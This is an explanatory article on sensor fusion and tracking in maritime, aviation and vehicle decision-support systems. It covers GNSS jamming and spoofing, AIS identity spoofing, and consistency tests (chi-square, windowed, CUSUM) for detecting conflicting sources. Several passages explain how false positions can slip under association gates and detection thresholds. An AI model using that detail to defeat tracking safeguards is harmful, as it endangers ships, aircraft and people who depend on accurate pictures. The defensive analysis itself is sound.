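# Spoofed tracks and conflicting sensors as reasons for a decision-support system to abstain

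## Tracks, sensor fusion and automated recognition

A decision-support system is software that turns data into assessments or recommendations for a person who decides. Ships' bridges, air traffic control centres and military headquarters use such software to follow what is moving around them. The software combines reports from radar, cameras and radio broadcasts into tracks, each a running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. It then labels each track as, for example, a ferry, an airliner or a hostile missile. The reports can be false or missing. Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that a receiver loses it, spoofing feeds the receiver a false signal that it accepts as real, and accidental interference can have similar effects. The system may then have conflicting reports, and it can respond by abstaining, which means withholding a judgment or recommendation it could have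 given.

A shore radar can detect a cargo ship a few miles off a harbour by the echo from its hull. The ship also broadcasts over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which the International Maritime Organization requires on passenger ships and on vessels above 300 gross tons. Each AIS message carries the ship's identity and its position, speed and course from GPS, according to *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026), a study of false GPS positions in the traffic of more than 367,000 vessels.

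*Fusion of Sensor Measurements and Target-Provided Information in Multitarget Tracking* (Gaglione, Braca and colleagues, 2021) divides sources into non-cooperative and cooperative. Non-cooperative sources, such as radar, cameras and infrared sensors, measure an object without needing anything from it. Cooperative sources depend on what the object transmits about itself: AIS at sea, its counterpart ADS-B in the air, and identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge and reply that marks friendly aircraft. Radar can therefore detect a ship whose crew wants to stay hidden, but it doesn't provide the ship's name. AIS does, if the ship transmits. However, an AIS message only repeats what the ship's own equipment has put into it, so even an honest crew can broadcast a false position if the ship's satellite-navigation receiver is wrong.

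### From report to track

A radar report gives a range and a bearing at a certain moment. Some reports come from waves or rain, and some ships return no echo on a given sweep. So the software first has to work out which reports belong to which ship, a step called association.

*NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a shipboard system matches AIS contacts to radar contacts, with data from a voyage off Zhoushan in eastern China. The software compares every AIS contact with every radar contact on latitude, longitude, speed and course. It divides each difference by its expected error, combines the results into one number (the Mahalanobis distance) and discards any pair that scores above 3, a cut-off called the gate. An assignment algorithm then picks the one-to-one matching with the lowest total distance from the remaining pairs. With the paper's error settings, a radar echo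 and an AIS position can be 0.015 degrees of latitude apart, about 1.7 km, and still count as one ship if longitude, speed and course agree. That is loose, but a tight gate would show one ship as two whenever the radar was slightly off. In ordinary traffic, the method still missed a fifth of the true pairs, and about one in six of the pairs it declared was wrong.

Once a report has a track to go to, the software uses it to correct the track. The standard method goes back to Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*. A Kalman filter keeps an estimate of the ship's position and motion, and a figure for how uncertain that estimate is. It first predicts: it moves the ship along at its last known speed and course, and widens the uncertainty, because the ship may have turned. Then a report arrives and the filter updates. For a single coordinate, two lines are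 enough:

r = z − p, with expected spread √(P + R)

p′ = p + K·r, where K = P / (P + R)

Here p is the predicted position, z the reported one, P the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the sensor's error. The difference r is the residual, which engineers often call the innovation. The corrected position p′ lies between the prediction and the report, nearer to whichever has the smaller variance.

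A residual is hard to interpret without dividing it by its expected spread. Suppose the prediction has a typical error of 100 m, and the sensors have the errors used in a simulation by Gaglione and colleagues, 250 m for radar range and 10 m for a self-reported position. A radar report 300 m from the prediction is then unremarkable, at 1.1 times the expected spread, and moves the track 41 m. A self-reported position 300 m from the prediction is at three times the expected spread and moves the track 297 m.

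The track's uncertainty after an update depends only on P and R, not on r. A report far from the prediction therefore leaves the track with the same calculated uncertainty as a report that matches it.

When no report arrives, the filter cannot correct its prediction. The autonomous boat described in *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (2022) runs one Kalman filter for each radar target. When a target vanishes, the boat runs only that filter's prediction step.

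### Why fusion helps, and what it assumes

Sensor fusion combines reports or tracks from several sources into one picture. Most systems build a track from each source and then merge the tracks. Gaglione and colleagues instead feed the raw reports from two kinds of source into a single estimator.

The case for fusion is that combining sensors can reduce random error. If two sensors have independent errors of the same typical size, averaging their readings reduces the typical error by a factor of √2, because the errors often partly cancel. Averaging four such sensors halves the error. When the errors differ in size, the best average weights each sensor by the inverse of its error variance.

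The weights matter a good deal. Liu and colleagues followed a ferry that carried a GPS logger and compared several estimates of its position with the log. Radar alone had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 215 and AIS alone 87; the paper gives no unit for these figures, though metres would fit its other distances. A fixed-weight average of the two came out at 100, worse than AIS by itself. A Kalman filter reached 78, and the authors' own method, in which the radar's weight falls with distance, reached 70. (The constants printed in the paper would give radar at most one part in 8,000 of the weight at any range. That is hard to square with so large a gain over AIS alone, so the weights in the actual run were probably different.)

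Fusion also helps keep tracks from breaking up. In a simulation by Gaglione and colleagues, nine ships crossed an area watched by two radars, each of which detected a given ship only half the time. Six of the ships also broadcast their positions. With radar alone, the software used an average of 3.64 different tracks for each ship over its lifetime. Adding the broadcasts reduced this to 2.45. When the software ignored the identity codes and treated the broadcasts as readings from another anonymous radar, the average was between 3.67 and 4.81, no better than with radar alone, so much of the benefit evidently came from the identity codes.

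These fusion methods assume that errors are random, centred on the truth, independent from one source to the next, and of roughly known size. Liu and colleagues model the AIS error as a small constant that represents ordinary satellite navigation noise. Gaglione and colleagues allow for lost and garbled messages, but they assume that every self-report comes from a real ship and "cannot be a false alarm". That is a fair simplification for normal harbour traffic, but it fails when someone broadcasts the position of a ship that does not exist. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) attribute the general weakness to reliance on "benign models of sensing". They also point out that ordinary tracking software already filters out false objects that move in impossible ways, so the false objects that remain are those that move like real ones.

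With the earlier figures of 250 m error for a radar fix and 10 m for a broadcast, the best weights put 99.8 per cent on the broadcast. If both reports are genuine, the combined error is 9.99 m, so adding the radar reduces the error by less than a centimetre. If the broadcast is false by 500 m, the gap between the two reports is still only twice its expected spread, and a gate set at 3 lets the pair through. The fused position is then 499 m from the truth, with a stated error of 10 m. The same gap in the same direction over twenty reports would be conspicuous, but only if somebody were looking for it. In this example the radar was useful almost entirely as a check on the broadcast, and averaging the two reports loses that check.

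### Recognition and recommendation

Recognition assigns a type or identity to a track. The cargo ship's name arrived with its AIS message, so the remaining step is to match that name to something a person can see. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review of the field, states that the purpose of combining AIS with a camera is to show a vessel's appearance and identity together.

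In Liu and colleagues' system, an image model draws a box around each ship in the video. The software pairs the boxes with fused tracks by bearing and distance, then writes the identity, speed and course from the track onto the image. It paired 83 per cent of the hand-labelled examples correctly, and 75 per cent in narrow channels; using bearing alone, it paired 32 per cent correctly overall. The watchkeeper sees a hull with a name above it, a single label that combines the camera's image of the hull with the name sent by the ship's transmitter. Because the pairing uses only bearing and distance, the software would put a ferry's name on a tanker if the tanker's position matched the track.

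The last step is the recommendation. On a ship's bridge, this may be a warning that two ships will pass too close. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways on the US military's use of these systems, gives a much broader example, in which software fuses intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets. Each target comes with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. The memo lists spoofed sensor data among the possible causes of such a system misidentifying a target.

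Koch (2024), chief scientist at the German defence research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, argues in an opinion piece that commanders need reliable situation pictures and also "insight into their deficiencies". The processing chain makes this insight hard to provide. The tracking step attaches numerical residuals to individual reports, but several later stages of software reduce them to a label and perhaps a percentage before a ranked list reaches an analyst. Unless the designers deliberately kept the residuals available, the analyst cannot see that the radar and the broadcast disagreed.

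### Incoherence and abstention

Reports are incoherent, in the sense used here, if they are very unlikely to be true together given the known errors of each source. For example, the reports are incoherent if the broadcast places the cargo ship eleven nautical miles up the coast while radar and camera both show a ship of the same size off the harbour, and there is no second ship to explain the difference. Radar error could not plausibly account for eleven miles. The definition does not specify which report is false or why.

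Several ordinary problems look similar on a screen. The mildest is noise, as when radar places a ship 200 m from its broadcast position but is only accurate to 250 m. Low confidence can occur even when the sources agree. In haze, an image model may assign 55 per cent to "tanker" and 45 per cent to "bulk carrier" while every source agrees on the ship's position and movement. The evidence is thin, and more of it would help. Incoherent reports, by contrast, may each carry very high confidence.

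Losing one data source can produce a jump that looks like a contradiction. When Liu and colleagues simulated the loss of AIS and switched a fused track straight to radar, the ship's tracked position jumped 210 m, although the ship had done nothing unusual. Blending the old track's prediction into the radar data cut the jump to 23 m. This smoothing steadies the display, but it could also reduce a jump that someone should notice.

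Misaligned sensors are the hardest case to distinguish from incoherence. A camera mounted one degree off true shifts every ship five nautical miles away by about 160 m, always to the same side. Liu and colleagues partly blame camera installation error for the weaker results of pairing by bearing alone in open water. Reports from such a camera do conflict with the radar, but only because the misalignment is missing from the list of known errors. Measuring the angle and correcting for it removes the conflict. An offset suggests a mounting error when it is constant across every contact rather than limited to one ship among thirty.

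A system abstains only when it withholds a label or recommendation it could have given, so a system with no data on a ship is not abstaining. It can abstain on one output while still giving others. For example, the display may keep showing the cargo ship's track but leave off its name. If the system also hands the case to a named person or to another system, the abstention is a deferral.

Some parts of the chain already abstain in a limited way. The shipboard software leaves a ship in the video unnamed if no track matches it closely enough. The tracker of Gaglione and colleagues confirms that an object exists only when the computed probability passes a threshold, set at 0.95 in their simulation. But these cut-offs apply only to a single pairing or track, and they rely on the same assumption as the rest of the calculations, that errors come from noise rather than deception. They do not determine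 what should happen to the final recommendation.

When the cargo ship appears in two places at once, the software could try to resolve the conflict, either by dropping the broadcast and keeping the radar or by splitting the ship into two tracks. It could show one position and one name as usual, despite the conflict. Or it could withhold the name, or the advice that depends on it, and alert the watchkeeper that the sources conflict. Which of these should a system do when its sources disagree?

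## How jamming, spoofing and accidental interference corrupt the inputs

Whether a decision-support system should abstain depends partly on what is wrong with its picture. The software can display an object that doesn't exist, lose track of a real one, put it in the wrong place or misidentify it. It can also have the wrong position for the ship or aircraft that carries it. Any of these errors can come from an attack, a fault or interference from someone else's equipment, and one cause often produces several errors at once.

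Much of the harm from interference with global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, is indirect, because AIS and ADS-B messages carry positions that a GNSS receiver computed. Interference with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, is a concern mainly for cars, robots and drones.

| Error in the picture | Sources that can suffer it | Usual effect on the tracks |
|---|---|---|
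| An object that isn't there | Radar, lidar, camera, AIS, ADS-B | A new track, with predictions that fill the gaps between false reports |
| A real object missing | Radar, lidar, camera; AIS, ADS-B or IFF when the transmitter falls silent | A track that runs on prediction and then disappears |
| A real object in the wrong place | AIS and ADS-B after a bad GNSS fix; radar, lidar, camera | A track that drifts, or two tracks for one object |
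| A real object with the wrong identity | AIS, ADS-B, IFF, camera | A good track under a wrong name, or a broken track |
| The system's own position wrong | GNSS and motion sensors | A shift in every object that the system measures from its own position |

### Objects that do not exist

One false echo does little harm, because a tracker usually needs several consistent reports to confirm an object. But once a false track exists, the tracker's predictions keep it going between reports. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences for self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, and mapped how each error passes from one module to the next. It gives as a general rule that tracking can make an intermittent detection error continuous. A false car that appears in only some lidar scans can therefore become a steady track. The prediction module may then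 forecast that this car will cut in, causing the vehicle to brake unnecessarily.

A second sensor should help, since a camera can contradict a false lidar object, but there is little evidence on how often it does. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey, researchers had tested only four against a system that fuses sensors. The other 55 results show how a single sensor fails but don't establish how often a fused system would. Fusion doesn't guarantee protection, since in one of the surveyed attacks false lidar data alone was enough to dominate the fused result.

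*SpoofTrackBench* (Le and Le, 2025) measured how far false reports pull a radar track from an object's true position. Le and Le simulated three moving objects and one stationary object, then added three kinds of false report to the radar data. Ghost reports matched no real object, drift reports moved gradually away from an object's true position, and mirror reports reflected that position across a line. Two standard trackers processed the data. The nearest-neighbour tracker matches reports to tracks one to one, much as the shipboard software matched AIS contacts to radar. The probabilistic tracker moves each track to a weighted average of all the reports inside its gate.

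Ghost reports left the nearest-neighbour tracks 66 m from the truth and the probabilistic tracks 77 m from it. With drift reports, the nearest-neighbour tracks were 77 m off and the probabilistic tracks 66 m, and with mirror reports the errors were 72 m and 75 m respectively. Neither method was better overall, perhaps partly because both have the same average error when a true report and a false one fit the track equally well. If the two reports lie 200 m apart, the probabilistic tracker gives each half the weight and is always 100 m off. The nearest-neighbour tracker picks the true report half the time and is 200 m off otherwise, which also averages 100 m.

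These results are weak evidence. The table of errors has no figure for tracking without false reports, and objects flying close together disrupted the tracks even in clean data, so ordinary tracking error may account for part of the 66 to 77 m. Le and Le report an overall average of 76.24 m, but the mean of their six results is 72.33 m. They also don't report the variation between runs, so the 11 m differences between trackers could be due to chance.

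### Real objects that disappear

Jamming mostly removes information. A receiver that loses the satellite signals has no position to pass to the AIS transponder, which may then stop transmitting. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a ship that sent no AIS messages for nearly an hour. After an hour at 15 knots, a ship can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its last reported position. Radar can still track the ship if it is in range, but doesn't identify it.

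Radar, lidar and cameras can also lose objects. Deliberate interference can cause this, and so can fog, heavy rain and snow, which degrade lidar. Zhang and colleagues point out that trackers tolerate occasional missed reports, so an object has to stay hidden for some time before its track disappears. This tolerance is useful in normal operation, but it also means that a display can show a firm position for an object that no sensor has detected for several scans.

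A missing broadcast can also lead to a wrong judgment about intent. Insurers and ports watch for AIS silence as a sign of illicit trade, according to *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, but interference silences honest ships as well. Hunt reported for CNN in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* that interference in the Gulf in early 2026 led some tankers to turn back or "go dark". That term covers both ships that stop broadcasting and ships whose broadcasts nobody can detect, and a screening rule that treats dark ships as suspicious would flag both.

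### Real objects in the wrong place

Spoofing can do more damage than jamming because the equipment still seems to work. If a counterfeit signal stronger than the real one covers an area, each affected ship's GNSS receiver computes a false position, and its AIS transponder broadcasts that position under the ship's real name. A shore station may then receive false positions from a hundred ships whose crews are not trying to deceive anyone.

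Those hundred reports have a common cause, meaning one fault or deception that corrupts several sources at once because they depend on the same thing. So agreement among the ships is almost no evidence that their positions are right. The same is true of aircraft that report their positions by ADS-B.

*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, by researchers at Georgia Tech, reports that the AIS positions of dozens of ships in the eastern Mediterranean jumped to the same small area at Queen Alia airport in Jordan. The jumps came in bursts that coincided with escalations of the war in Gaza. The researchers infer that air defences were probably the source of the spoofing and that the ships were not the target.

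The tracking software's response to a false position depends on the size of the error. Suppose the cargo ship off the harbour broadcasts a position at an airport 300 km away. The gap is far outside any reasonable gate, so the software doesn't pair the broadcast with the radar echo. It keeps the radar track without a name, and may start another track at the airport under the ship's name. Few watchkeepers would believe the track at the airport, but the unnamed echo is more dangerous because it looks like a vessel hiding its identity. A displacement of a few hundred metres, like the 500 m error in the earlier example, passes the gate, and the fused track, still under the ship's name, shifts towards the false position.

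The shape of a false track also affects how easy it is to detect. The Georgia Tech researchers found 31 zones with persistent anomalies, with straight lines dominating in 14 and circles in 11. Perfect circles stand out on a chart, but a straight track at a constant bearing could belong to a real ship, and a test for impossible motion may not flag it after the initial jump.

When only one ship has a false position, the ship itself is often the cause. The sanctioned tanker *Hyperion* appeared at inland positions near Vladivostok during voyages between Russia and China, while other ships on the same route at the time had normal tracks. The study concludes that the ship falsified its own reports. Local authorities could see the tanker, so the false positions were probably meant for distant regulators and commodity trackers who rely on satellite AIS data.

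Software that screens ships for sanctions can wrongly flag a ship because its reported position is false. Hunt quotes a Windward analyst who says that ships with false positions on Iranian land attract unwanted attention from banks and insurers. Newsinfo's Russian-language *Суда внезапно оказались под подозрением* gives a more specific account from Alex Fielding, head of the company Privateer. He says spoofing moved a tanker's reported position from Fujairah in the United Arab Emirates to the Iranian island of Kharg, and its bank transactions were then frozen for 45 days. The account doesn't name the ship, and Fielding has a commercial interest in independent checks on AIS, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. The mechanism is plausible, though, because combining the ship's correct name with its false position would produce the label "called at an Iranian port".

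### Real objects with the wrong identity

AIS distinguishes ships by a number called the Maritime Mobile Service Identity. Two real ships sometimes transmit the same number because of a mistake, a recycled number or deliberate copying. The Georgia Tech team checked its method in 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, where the method should have flagged almost no vessels. It flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of vessels in the median port and 0.8 per cent in Hamburg. The team attributes the Hamburg figure to reused numbers.

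Identity codes kept tracks from breaking up in the simulation by Gaglione and colleagues, but they are less reliable when two ships use the same number. If the software treats the number as proof of identity, it joins reports from both ships into one track that jumps between distant places. If it gives priority to position, it shows two tracks with the same number. In either case, the watchkeeper cannot tell from AIS alone which ship the number belongs to.

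Some ships exploit this confusion. FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times, describes sanctioned Russian tankers that appeared in two places at once. One, the *Pirop*, transmitted positions about 800 km apart on 27 August. The Georgia Tech study estimates that between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships probably falsified their own AIS data, depending on how strict the test is. These cases are hard to identify partly because a suspicious track under a sanctioned ship's number may mean either that the ship is hiding or that another ship is impersonating it.

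A camera can assign the wrong type to an object whose position is correct, and the error may then destroy the track. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on a recorded driving scene from nuScenes, a public dataset, using published programs for detection, tracking and prediction. They changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" while its measured position stayed correct. The tracker handled the two types separately, so it started a motorcycle track and eventually discarded the car's track along with its history. The new track was too short for the prediction program to use, so the car had no forecast. The demonstration covers one scene and one set of programs, and Zhang and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept.

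A broken transponder or interference can prevent a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, so a missing reply doesn't show that an aircraft is hostile. Misidentification can be fatal even without enemy deception. Patriot crews in 2003 and the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* in 2024 shot down friendly aircraft that they had mistaken for missiles.

### A system with its own position wrong

Radar, lidar and cameras measure where objects are relative to the sensor. To put those objects on a chart or compare them with AIS, the software needs its own ship's position. If that position is two kilometres too far east, so is every radar contact on the chart. AIS contacts from unaffected ships stay where they were, so the radar and AIS positions no longer match. But neighbouring ships may well have false positions too. If their offset is the same as the ship's own, radar and AIS can agree while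 both are wrong.

The best-known recent case is the container ship *MSC Antonia*, which ran aground in the Red Sea off Jeddah in May 2025. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* reports that on the navigators' map, the ship appeared to jump hundreds of miles south and move off in a new direction. The crew became disoriented and the ship grounded. Salvage took more than five weeks, and the damage ran to millions of dollars.

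The false signal had probably been there for months. The Georgia Tech study found straight false tracks near Port Sudan in January 2025 at the same latitude as the *MSC Antonia*'s false track, matching to the fifth decimal place, or about a metre. On 21 January, the reported position of the bulk carrier *Charmous* jumped onto such a line, and at least 11 other ships within 50 km showed the same displacement at overlapping times. Separate faults on a dozen ships are an unlikely explanation. The study infers that one source kept operating or came back, though AIS data can't show where the source was or who ran it.

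Aircraft have similar problems. A commercial pilot told Hunt that cockpit maps had shifted by up to a mile from the actual flight path. False altitude information had triggered "pull up" commands, and some systems had placed the aircraft on a taxiway during take-off. In these cases the pilot receives an urgent instruction with no indication that it depends on a bad fix.

False GNSS data can also corrupt sensors that seem independent of GNSS. Some vehicles use GNSS data to correct lidar scans for the vehicle's own movement, so a false fix can distort the scans. Zhang and colleagues doubt that an outsider could exploit this precisely in practice, because the published attack assumes access to the victim's lidar data. Even if they are right, lidar corrected this way is not a fully independent check on GNSS.

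Very small errors in a prediction program's input can have large effects on its forecasts. In another demonstration, Zhang and colleagues shifted a vehicle's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. This moved all the tracked objects together, and under one shift the program forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the first. They chose that shift because it caused trouble, so the result doesn't show how often an error of that size would do so.

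### How common GNSS interference is

The Georgia Tech study is the most detailed public measurement for ships. It appeared on 29 September 2026, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), a page from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation. The researchers took AIS data from late November 2024 to early February 2025 and used a Kalman filter to predict each ship's next position. They flagged positions more than 5 km from the prediction, speeds above 60 knots and ships on land. They counted an episode only if at least 70 per cent of a ship's positions over half an hour failed one of these tests. They found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, totalling about 31,000 hours.

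The 31 zones are places where many ships had episodes at the same time. Thirteen match outside evidence of spoofing, nine have distinctive patterns that nobody had reported before, and nine are only suggestive. The researchers graded the zones themselves, without blinding, and had no recordings from the ships' receivers. They did reproduce a one-day event in the Gulf of Mexico using separate public data from the US government, so an artefact of the commercial data feed is a less likely explanation.

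The strict test misses displacements under 5 km and episodes under half an hour, so the true amount of spoofing is probably higher. Looser tests can greatly overcount. For the Gulf of Mexico event, the strict test flags 13 ships, while a test that counts any single violation flags 1,196. Before the researchers removed obviously impossible points, 36 per cent of all ships had at least one position more than 5 km from the prediction.

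Commercial counts for 2026 are much larger but inconsistent. The United States and Israel began strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and Hunt gives two companies' figures for the Gulf region. Windward, a shipping intelligence firm, counted more than 1,100 commercial ships with disrupted navigation in Emirati, Qatari, Omani and Iranian waters on the first day. Lloyd's List Intelligence, a maritime data company, logged 1,735 interference events on 655 ships from the start of the war to 3 March, most of them lasting three to four hours. It counted fewer ships in four days than Windward did in one. The companies must be using different definitions or different data, so adding their figures together or reading them as a trend would be a mistake.

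Windward reported 124,235 affected ships worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, with an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*. That is nearly fifty times the 2,663 ships in the Georgia Tech study, which covered a slightly shorter period. Interference became more common between the two periods, but differences in what counts as an incident probably explain much of the gap.

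Few of these incidents end in a known accident, and accident counts leave out near misses. In a talk quoted in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, said GNSS interference caused two groundings and one collision in 2025, at a combined cost of close to $100 million. The collision is presumably the one between the tankers *Adalynn* and *Front Eagle* in June 2025, which *Front Eagle*'s operator described only as a "navigational" incident.

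### The same errors without an attacker

Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach reported GPS outages by radio. Haley and Goward later gathered evidence that AIS positions jumped on at least seven ships and that one large container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. Aircraft over the Channel Islands and fixed GPS reference stations recorded anomalies in the same hour. The affected area spanned more than 100 miles, including the traffic separation lanes into Los Angeles and Long Beach. Visibility was good, and every ship reached port safely.

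The source was probably friendly. Minutes of the local harbour safety committee say that Coast Guard personnel identified a GPS test as the likely cause. Haley and Goward point to one at the Point Mugu Sea Range, though they caution that the data are inconclusive. The AIS traces alone would have looked like spoofing by an enemy. The Coast Guard's monthly schedule of GPS tests was better evidence of the cause than anything in the ships' data. The Gulf interference in 2026 was deliberate, but much of it was likewise aimed at drones and missiles, not at the commercial ships it affected.

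Position errors can also be much larger than a tracker assumes when there is no interference. According to the Georgia Tech study, signals that reflect off buildings or cranes can move a GPS position by up to a few hundred metres. That is far below the study's 5 km threshold, but if a harbour tracker assumes a 10 m error for broadcast positions, a 200 m reflection error would be twenty times larger than expected and produce a very large residual.

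Zhang and colleagues showed that out-of-step sensors can make objects disappear from a fused picture. Using recorded driving data, they delayed the lidar by one second before a program fused it with the camera. The fused picture displaced some objects and omitted others, including a vehicle 10 m ahead. They were illustrating a possible attack, but a wrong clock or an overloaded processor could also delay a sensor. In one second a ship at 15 knots moves about 8 m and an airliner at cruising speed moves about 250 m, so a timing fault that hardly matters in a harbour could split an aircraft into two tracks. Similarly, careless measurement of an antenna's position during installation could cause the error of less than a metre in a vehicle's own position. Accidental faults like these would corrupt the fused picture in the same way as an attack, so the picture alone would not show which had occurred.

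## Testing whether sources agree on position and motion

Software can check for corrupted data by calculating how unusual the difference between two sources' reports of the same object would be if both sources were working normally.

### A score for disagreement

Suppose a radar track and an AIS report give positions for the cargo ship that differ by 300 m east to west and 450 m north to south. Like any residual, this gap has to be compared with its expected spread. If the two sources have independent errors, their variances add, so a radar track with a typical error of 149.7 m on each axis and an AIS report with a typical error of 10 m give an expected spread of 150 m on each axis.

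The gap is then 2 expected spreads on one axis and 3 on the other. Squaring and adding these gives a score of 4 + 9 = 13, called the normalised squared residual. For a difference d with expected covariance S, the general formula is:

T = dᵀ S⁻¹ d

The matrix S contains the variance of the difference on each axis and the covariance between the axes. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to gaps in directions where the sensors are imprecise. Radar often measures range better than bearing, so its errors can spread along a diagonal on the chart. The same gap scores 9.3 if the east and north errors have a correlation of 0.5, but 25.3 if the correlation is −0.5, because the gap then lies in a direction where the radar should be accurate.

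The threshold comes from the distribution of T when both sources are sound. If the errors follow a normal distribution, T follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for each quantity in the comparison. With two quantities, the chance that T exceeds a threshold t is e^(−t/2). Setting this chance to 1 per cent gives a threshold of 9.21, and 0.1 per cent gives 13.82. The score of 13 exceeds the first threshold but not the second. Two sound sources would differ at least this much about once in 665 comparisons.

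The same threshold rejects more true pairs when the score covers more quantities. The shipboard system of Liu and colleagues applies a gate of 3 to the square root of a score like T, which corresponds to T = 9. With two quantities, that gate would reject 1.1 per cent of true pairs. Their system compares four, so it would reject 6.1 per cent even if every error matched the settings. This may explain part of the fifth of true pairs that the method missed.

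The result also depends heavily on the assumed spread. In the example, a spread of 200 m would give a score of 7.3, which passes both tests, while a spread of 100 m would give 29.3, which fails both.

### Counting false alarms

A system that tests 1,000 tracks every 10 seconds makes 6,000 comparisons a minute. Even if every source is sound, the 99 per cent threshold produces 60 false alarms a minute, and the 99.9 per cent threshold produces 6. No watch team could investigate six new alarms every minute. To limit false alarms to one a day, the system would need a threshold of about 32. With a 150 m spread, a broadcast position could then be nearly 850 m from the radar track without raising an alarm.

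Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, express the same trade-off in terms of the average number of tests between false alarms, which is one divided by the false-alarm rate. For a single track tested every 10 seconds, the 99.9 per cent threshold gives a false alarm about every 2 hours 47 minutes. That setting might be acceptable on a ship following one contact but would be useless in a regional traffic centre.

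These figures assume normally distributed errors, and real AIS data contain many more extreme values. The Kalman filter in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* assumes position errors of roughly a kilometre. If the errors were normal, far fewer than one report in a thousand would be more than 5 km from the prediction, but in the raw data 15 in a thousand were. Some of these reports came from spoofed ships, but 3 in a thousand remained after the researchers removed positions on land and speeds above 60 knots.

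The researchers therefore chose their 5 km threshold from the observed residuals instead of a chi-square table. The exact value mattered little for their main result. Every threshold they tried between 2 and 10 km recovered all 31 zones, although the number of episodes varied by a third. A rough threshold was enough because they looked for many ships with the same anomaly, but a system that has to judge one ship cannot rely on other ships showing the same anomaly.

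### Small errors that persist

A single test can miss a small error that is present in every report. Suppose the cargo ship's AIS position is always 225 m too far east, with the same expected spread of 150 m. Its reports would score 4.25 on average, which is higher than the average of 2 for sound reports but well under the 99 per cent threshold.

A windowed test adds up the scores of the last several reports. Over twenty reports, the total for reliable sources averages 40, and the 99 per cent threshold is 63.7. The total for the displaced reports averages 85, and the windowed test would catch them about nine times in ten. Testing each of the twenty reports separately, with a threshold high enough to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 1 per cent, would catch them only about one time in four.

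This calculation requires the errors in the twenty comparisons to be independent. The error in a smoothed radar track changes slowly, so a track that is 100 m off in one comparison will probably be about 100 m off in the next. The total then varies more than it would with independent errors, and a threshold taken from the chi-square table produces more false alarms. Comparing each broadcast with a fresh radar report instead of the track reduces this problem.

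Tunga and colleagues give thresholds for a system with three sensors and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The threshold is 7.81 for one set of readings, 21.03 for the sum of 4 and 179.58 for the sum of 50. Per set of readings, this is 7.81, 5.26 and 3.59, and the average score without any fault is 3. A steady error therefore has to be smaller to go unnoticed when the window is longer. Because the score grows with the square of the error, the 50-reading window reduces the largest steady error that can escape by about a third. (One formula in the paper implies a much bigger reduction, but it divides by the window length where the derivation calls for its square root.)

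The paper also covers the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which has no fixed window. After each report, the software updates a running total:

C ← max(0, C + T − b)

The constant b is close to the average score of sound reports, so these reports keep the total near zero. A run of slightly high scores makes the total climb until it crosses an alarm threshold. In Tunga and colleagues' simulation of a chemical reactor, undetected disturbances were smallest with CUSUM and largest with the single test.

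A twenty-report window takes 200 seconds to fill if reports arrive every 10 seconds, and it can hide a brief error. If one report scores 13 and the other nineteen are ordinary, the total is about 51, which raises no alarm. A system that needs to catch both brief and persistent errors can run single-report and windowed tests together, but it then has to divide its allowed false-alarm rate between them. Neither test helps much if the track gradually follows the false reports, because the residuals then stay small.

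### Checks against physical limits

Some reports are impossible regardless of sensor error. The Georgia Tech researchers set their speed limit at 60 knots because typical container ships are designed for 19 to 25 knots and fast patrol craft reach 35 to 45 in a sprint. They allowed a margin of 1 km before counting a ship as on land, since small errors near a coast could otherwise make a ship that was reporting truthfully appear to be ashore. Departures from the predicted track accounted for 52 per cent of the anomalous episodes, impossible speeds for 45 per cent and positions on land for 3 per cent.

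A speed check depends on accurate timestamps. A ship at 15 knots covers 2.3 km in five minutes. If network delays make two messages sent five minutes apart seem ten seconds apart, the ship's apparent speed is 450 knots. Predictions also become less reliable over long gaps between messages. The Georgia Tech researchers restarted their filter after any gap of more than seven minutes, so their prediction test couldn't detect a jump during a longer gap.

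*SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) searches AIS data from shore stations around the world for sudden jumps in ships' positions. The software flags a jump if both the distance and the implied speed are too large. It discards positions with a zero coordinate and jumps that run almost exactly north–south or east–west, since a transmission error in one coordinate could cause such jumps. Many of the remaining jumps were still hard to explain, so the software keeps an event only if at least two ships jump from the same area, typically within 10 km, to almost the same point, typically within 10 m.

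Even this rule lets some probable data errors through. Near Amsterdam, ships occasionally appeared to jump to distant places, including Africa, in a pattern that seemed to repeat daily. These events passed every check, and Winkel and colleagues cite them as an example of how hard it is to separate spoofing from bad data. Such a jump is certainly false, but a limit on speed can't identify its cause.

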